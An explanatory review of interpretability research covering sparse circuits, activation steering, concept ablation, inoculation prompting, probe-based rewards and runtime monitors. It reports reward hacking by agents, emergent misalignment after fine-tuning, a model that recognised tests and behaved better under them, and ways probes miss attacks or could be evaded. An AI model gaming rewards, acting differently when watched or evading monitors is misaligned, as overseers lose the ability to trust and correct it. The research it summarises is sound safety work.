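Part of the problem is that transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each contribute slightly to the right answer, and a circuit keeps two of them. The activations are now smaller, so the rescaling amplifies them, and two nodes can have the same effect as ten. Zhang's image study blocked this effect. When Drori also blocked it, the circuits became much larger. They handled new sentences better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

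Drori's results don't transfer directly to the quotation-mark circuit, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero while Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task then took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also showed that the sparse models did much worse at the tasks without the circuits' nodes. For the bracket circuit, their predictions about new inputs held in the full model, a test that an unfaithful circuit would probably fail. But they acknowledge that their circuits fall short of a strict standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, if an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them must not change how well the model does. A small circuit with a good score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the problem lies in how researchers extract circuits rather than in sparse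 training.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, give another reason for caution. They trained their own weight-sparse version of GPT-2 and extracted circuits for four tasks. In two of them, removing the circuit did little or no harm to performance, so the model must have had another way to do the task. But about a third of this model's weights were non-zero, far more than in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also chose nodes by estimating each one's effect, which Gao and colleagues had found produces much larger circuits than training switches.

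Their own method starts with a finished dense model and replaces each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. After further training, the new version of GPT-2 predicted text as well as the weight-sparse one (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45). This training used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the weight-sparse model. The new model's circuits passed the removal test on all four tasks.

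### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model matters at the Python words "import" and "from".

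They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it at "import" and "from" reduces that increase to 0.00002, the rule accounts for 1 − 0.00002/0.0004 = 95% of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of non-zero weights with a rule that passed on new text. The stricter test used ten more samples of text and required a reliably high average.

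| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results of the easier test. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same design and training text. On the stricter test, the share of weights with a reliable rule was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one.

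Drori's objection to the circuits doesn't apply to this study, because the full model keeps running with only one weight changed. The study is therefore good evidence that sparse training makes individual parts of a network easier to describe. But it doesn't answer the objection to the circuits themselves, because its rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Someone could know when each of nine connections matters without knowing how they work together. Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no rule that passed the stricter test. Some of those weights may matter in ways that a rule about a few neighbouring words can't express.

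### Sparse attention and sparse neurons

Weights aren't the only thing researchers can make sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduced the number of connections that attention makes between tokens, in models that had already been trained. They added a gate to each possible connection, which opens or closes depending on the two tokens. Further training then minimises

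expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is a limit close to the original model's loss. The program adjusts the strength of the penalty as it goes. While the loss is below τ, it pushes harder to close gates, and when the loss rises above τ, it eases off.

GPT-2's original loss was 3.48 and its limit was 3.50. For OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, they were 2.25 and 2.29. Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. These increases in loss mean that the probability given to the right next token typically fell by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo 0.44%.

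The circuits became simpler too. The original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads to copy a sequence of letters, while the sparse version needed nine. On other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections between components. However, for each model, Draye and colleagues reported whichever way of switching off components gave the smallest circuits, and Drori's experiments give reason not to select circuits for size. Draye and colleagues' method also leaves the neurons dense, so it can show which earlier words a prediction drew on but not what the model did with them.

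Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead. Each layer of their five-layer model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can respond to any one token. They measured how clear a neuron's role was by having a language model describe what the neuron responded to, then use that description to predict when it would respond to new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In their experiments, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight would require only about 2.3 times as many neurons overall to keep the loss the same, though nobody has shown that this holds for a large model.

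Researchers may not always need to change the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models describe circuits as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. If so, some of the difficulty in interpreting dense models may come from the methods for tracing circuits, and better methods would take far less compute than training sparse models from scratch.

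## Guiding and monitoring language models by their internal signals, since 2023

Engineers can often influence or monitor a language model by finding a signal inside it that rises and falls with something they care about, such as malice or uncertainty about a fact. During training they can use the signal to limit what the model learns, and after training they can use it to flag suspicious requests. Neither use requires tracing the model's circuits or training it with sparse weights.

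### How a direction can stand for a concept

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its activations, h. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If the points for malicious text lie consistently to one side of the points for ordinary text, the direction from one group to the other represents malice, at least roughly. The usual way to find it is to average the activations over texts that show the trait, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract:

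v = average h with the trait − average h without it

Suppose h had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). For a new token with h = (2, 1), the strength of the trait is h·v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

In 2023, Li et al. and Turner et al. used such directions to change what models write, a technique called steering. While the model runs, the program replaces h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions for personality traits. The method for finding them needs only a plain-language description of the trait and keeps the direction from the layer where steering has the strongest effect, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

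The subtraction captures everything that differs between the two sets of texts, so if the malicious examples are also ruder or longer, v will partly measure rudeness or length. Steering gives some protection against this mistake, because it shows how the model's behavior changes when its activations are shifted along v.

Steering a finished model can undo some of the effects of bad training, but often not all of them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test on Llama-3.3-70B after further training on risky financial advice. That training raised the share of misaligned answers to other questions from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered it to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. On a separate test of honesty, the steered model scored 75–79%, above the original model's 56%. The honesty direction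 came from the original model and still worked after the bad training.

### Removing a direction while the model learns

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. When those examples teach a model to give bad financial advice or write insecure code, the model can start to behave badly on other subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment.

In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning to prevent such side effects. A researcher finds the directions for the unwanted concepts, and during fine-tuning the program removes them from the activations:

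h − (h·v)v

In the example above, (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and its product with v is zero. Training adjusts weights only in ways that reduce the loss, and a change that makes the model more malicious along v can't reduce the loss while the program removes everything along v. Training therefore has to fit the examples in some other way. After fine-tuning, the program stops removing anything and the model runs normally.

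This is a training guardrail like a monotonic constraint, and it has the same weakness, since the model may learn the forbidden pattern by another route. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a related method that picks a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and discourages the model from strengthening them. Across six kinds of fine-tuning data, it reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task or the general quality of the model's answers. But after long enough fine-tuning, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers.

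### Supplying an unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, the opposite of ablation, adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the model's activations only during fine-tuning. Suppose the training examples would push the model three units along the direction for malice. If the program already adds three units, the weights don't have to change to produce that push. Once the program stops adding them, the model should be about as malicious as it was before fine-tuning.

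A prompt can have a similar effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and left it out when using the model. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples. The method also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-2.5-32B. A second 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, points out that this is simpler than steering because it changes only the prompts.

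The model may learn to misbehave only under certain conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that several common remedies, including some forms of inoculation, can leave bad behaviour that reappears when a prompt resembles the training examples. It also cites an experiment by Bejjani on a small Llama model, in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment were also its strongest triggers when reused later.

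*Conditional misalignment* doesn't test preventative steering, which it describes as uncommon in the production of commercial models. Steering may carry less of this risk, because users can't supply the vector in a prompt. But a prompt that asks for malice may well push the activations in much the same direction, and developers would need to test for that before relying on the method.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reviews both kinds of method and concludes that nobody has yet shown one that reliably prevents emergent misalignment without considerable downsides. One downside it mentions is that a model may learn the intended task less well.

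### Rewarding a model for its internal signals

Internal signals can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries various answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Checking a long essay for false claims is much more expensive, because another model has to look up each one.

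Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, therefore took the reward from probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations. They work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, and they used Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false, and the probes learned to predict its labels. The system then works in four steps:

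1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the system asks Gemma in a separate conversation to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The system multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance to get the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma's weights to earn higher rewards.

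After 360 training steps, the full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it made the rest of the answer more careful, which contributed 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. The system generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to pick the best. When the system didn't insert corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, the reduction was 31%. The original model achieved about the same reduction with the same monitoring and with corrections inserted, so a large part of the benefit came from monitoring rather than training.

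The training did little harm to general ability. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than one point. Prasad and colleagues also checked that Gemma hadn't simply become vaguer. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before.

The probes were also far cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to score the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800. When used to choose among 256 versions, the probes were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's own ratings of its corrections. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that its ratings didn't reflect.

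### Whether such training hides the behaviour

A common objection to training against a detector is that the model may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour. If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, training could change the weights so that false claims no longer activate the probe. The model would then receive high rewards for false claims, and the probe would stop working as a monitor.

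Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a copy of the original Gemma whose weights stay fixed. This copy reads the new model's text, so the new model can influence the reward only through what it writes. The new model could still learn to write false corrections that the probes reward. The ratings for legibility and relevance make that harder, but don't rule it out.

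They tested for it in two ways. They used Gemini, which did not set the rewards during training, to recheck the claims, and this confirmed that the rate of false ones had fallen. They also ran the reward probes on the new model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, and the probes worked about as well for choosing retractions and corrections. The probes should have done worse if training had disguised the signal inside the model.

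These results are encouraging for this system, but the evidence is limited. Gemini also supplied the labels used to train the probes, so the model could have learned to exploit a consistent error in Gemini's labeling that Gemini wouldn't detect. Prasad and colleagues checked labels manually to look for such errors. They also accept that much longer training might produce evasion. The *BLOCK-EM* experiments used a different method, but the return of misalignment in them shows why a result after 360 steps may not hold after many more.

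### Probes as runtime guardrails

A probe can also check a model in use without changing it. The simplest kind calculates

σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The system flags the request if this score is above a threshold. With the direction from the earlier example, suppose w = 2v and b = −5. A token with a strength of 2 gets σ(4 − 5) = 0.27, and one with a strength of 4 gets σ(8 − 5) = 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the second token. The model has already calculated h in order to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no work.

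Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a probe catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are right. For half of them to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%. A company that blocked every flagged request would block about ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

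Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed the probes. Harmless requests look much like harmful ones, since a security team and an attacker may both ask how a famous break-in worked. The researchers compared probes with language models that read and classify each request. When choosing the threshold for flagging a request, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

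| Test set | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
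| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. Ten harmful tokens that each score 5 barely change an average of −1 over 100,000 lines of harmless code. The chosen probe instead averages over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. But a longer prompt has more runs, so it is more likely that a harmless one will score high. A probe that took the highest score of any single token missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of the ordinary long ones.

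The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. In the example with 100 harmful requests in 100,000, its rates for short prompts would give about 91 correct flags and 699 false ones. That is far too many false alarms for automatic blocking, but checking the 790 flagged requests again costs much less than running a language model on all 100,000. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, using the probe for clear cases and a language model for requests with scores in the middle. Passing 8% of the requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

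These rates come from test sets, not live traffic, and the last two rows of the table show how much they depend on the kind of attack. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Every classifier they tested missed some attacks that used publicly known tricks.

### Long sessions and reward hacking

False alarms add up when a model works as an agent and carries out a long task in many steps. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests probes on 6,282 recorded agent sessions, divided into 116,589 chunks, about 19 per session. If each chunk of a harmless session had an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, 17% of harmless 19-chunk sessions would have at least one false alarm. A single false alarm can interrupt the whole task, so the paper sets the alarm threshold by the share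 of harmless sessions flagged, not the share of chunks.

The comparison also shows that the alarm threshold can be set more finely for probes than for language models that rate each chunk from 0 to 100. The language models give many chunks the same whole-number rating, so lowering the threshold by one point can push the false alarm rate past its target. A probe's score varies continuously, and it is available as each token arrives, before the chunk is complete.

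Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, earning a high score on a task through a shortcut its designers didn't intend, such as finding the answer key. In September 2026 Goodfire reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks. Those rates depend on a broad definition that includes copying a remembered solution word for word and reasoning about hidden tests.

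Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage was about computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither resembles the code examples, which makes it more likely that the direction represents gaming a measure rather than an incidental feature of the code.

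According to Goodfire, the probes caught cases that another language model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning, and they worked on data unlike their training examples. The probes take little enough compute to run on every attempt, so engineers could pause a training run when a probe fires, or use the probes to find tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

False alarms also make up a much smaller share of flags here than with cyberattacks. If half of 100,000 attempts involve reward hacking, a probe that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 47,500 correct flags and 500 false ones, so about 99% of its flags are correct. That share will fall as engineers fix the tasks and reward hacking becomes rarer, even if the probe stays equally good.

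### How much internal signals add

Detecting a behaviour that researchers already have in mind is easier than discovering an unknown one. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested the discovery of unknown behaviours with 720 versions of a small Gemma model. Each version had learned to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden decision tree of up to four levels to ten features. A second language model saw ten of a version's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the others.

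When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on input gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The gains were modest even though the rules were much simpler than those an auditor would find in a commercial model.

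Even such tests may make the tools look better than they are, because researchers usually plant the behaviour with a short period of extra training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used several training methods and made sure that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily the tools could reveal a quirk still depended heavily on the method. Quirks that the researchers had mixed into a model's normal training, which is closer to how real faults arise, were often harder to find. Goodfire's results are less open to this objection because nobody planted the reward hacking in the models it tested.

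### The turn to practical interpretability

Results like these have changed what the large laboratories work on. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had dropped the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now chooses a concrete safety problem, measures progress on it and tries simple methods first. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expecting probes built on the resulting features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found that the probes mostly did not.

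Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, partly because it was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's internal activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could discover that the original result was misleading without a full account of the model.

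One critic replied under the post that the most important scientific discoveries rarely come from people who can say in advance how their work will be useful. A defender of the new approach answered that most progress comes from small improvements. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want exploratory research to continue but think the field should judge its methods by the decisions those methods improve, and compare them with simpler alternatives. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods.

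Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so people can learn less from their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

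The UK's AI Security Institute cautioned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well. It also warned that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.
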